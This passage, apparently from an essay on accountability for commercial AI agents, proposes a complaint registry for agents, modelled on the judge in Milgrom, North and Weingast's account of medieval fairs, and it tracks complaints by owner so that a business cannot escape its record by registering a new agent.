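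The registry could avoid this problem by collecting complaints itself. The butcher would ask whether the agent had any unresolved complaints, and the registry would answer yes or no without revealing the agent's other names. This is close to the judge's list in Milgrom, North and Weingast's model of medieval fairs. The registry would also have to act somewhat like a judge, hearing the restaurant's side before recording a complaint and deciding when to delete old ones. It should track complaints by owner, because otherwise a restaurant could escape its record by registering a new agent.
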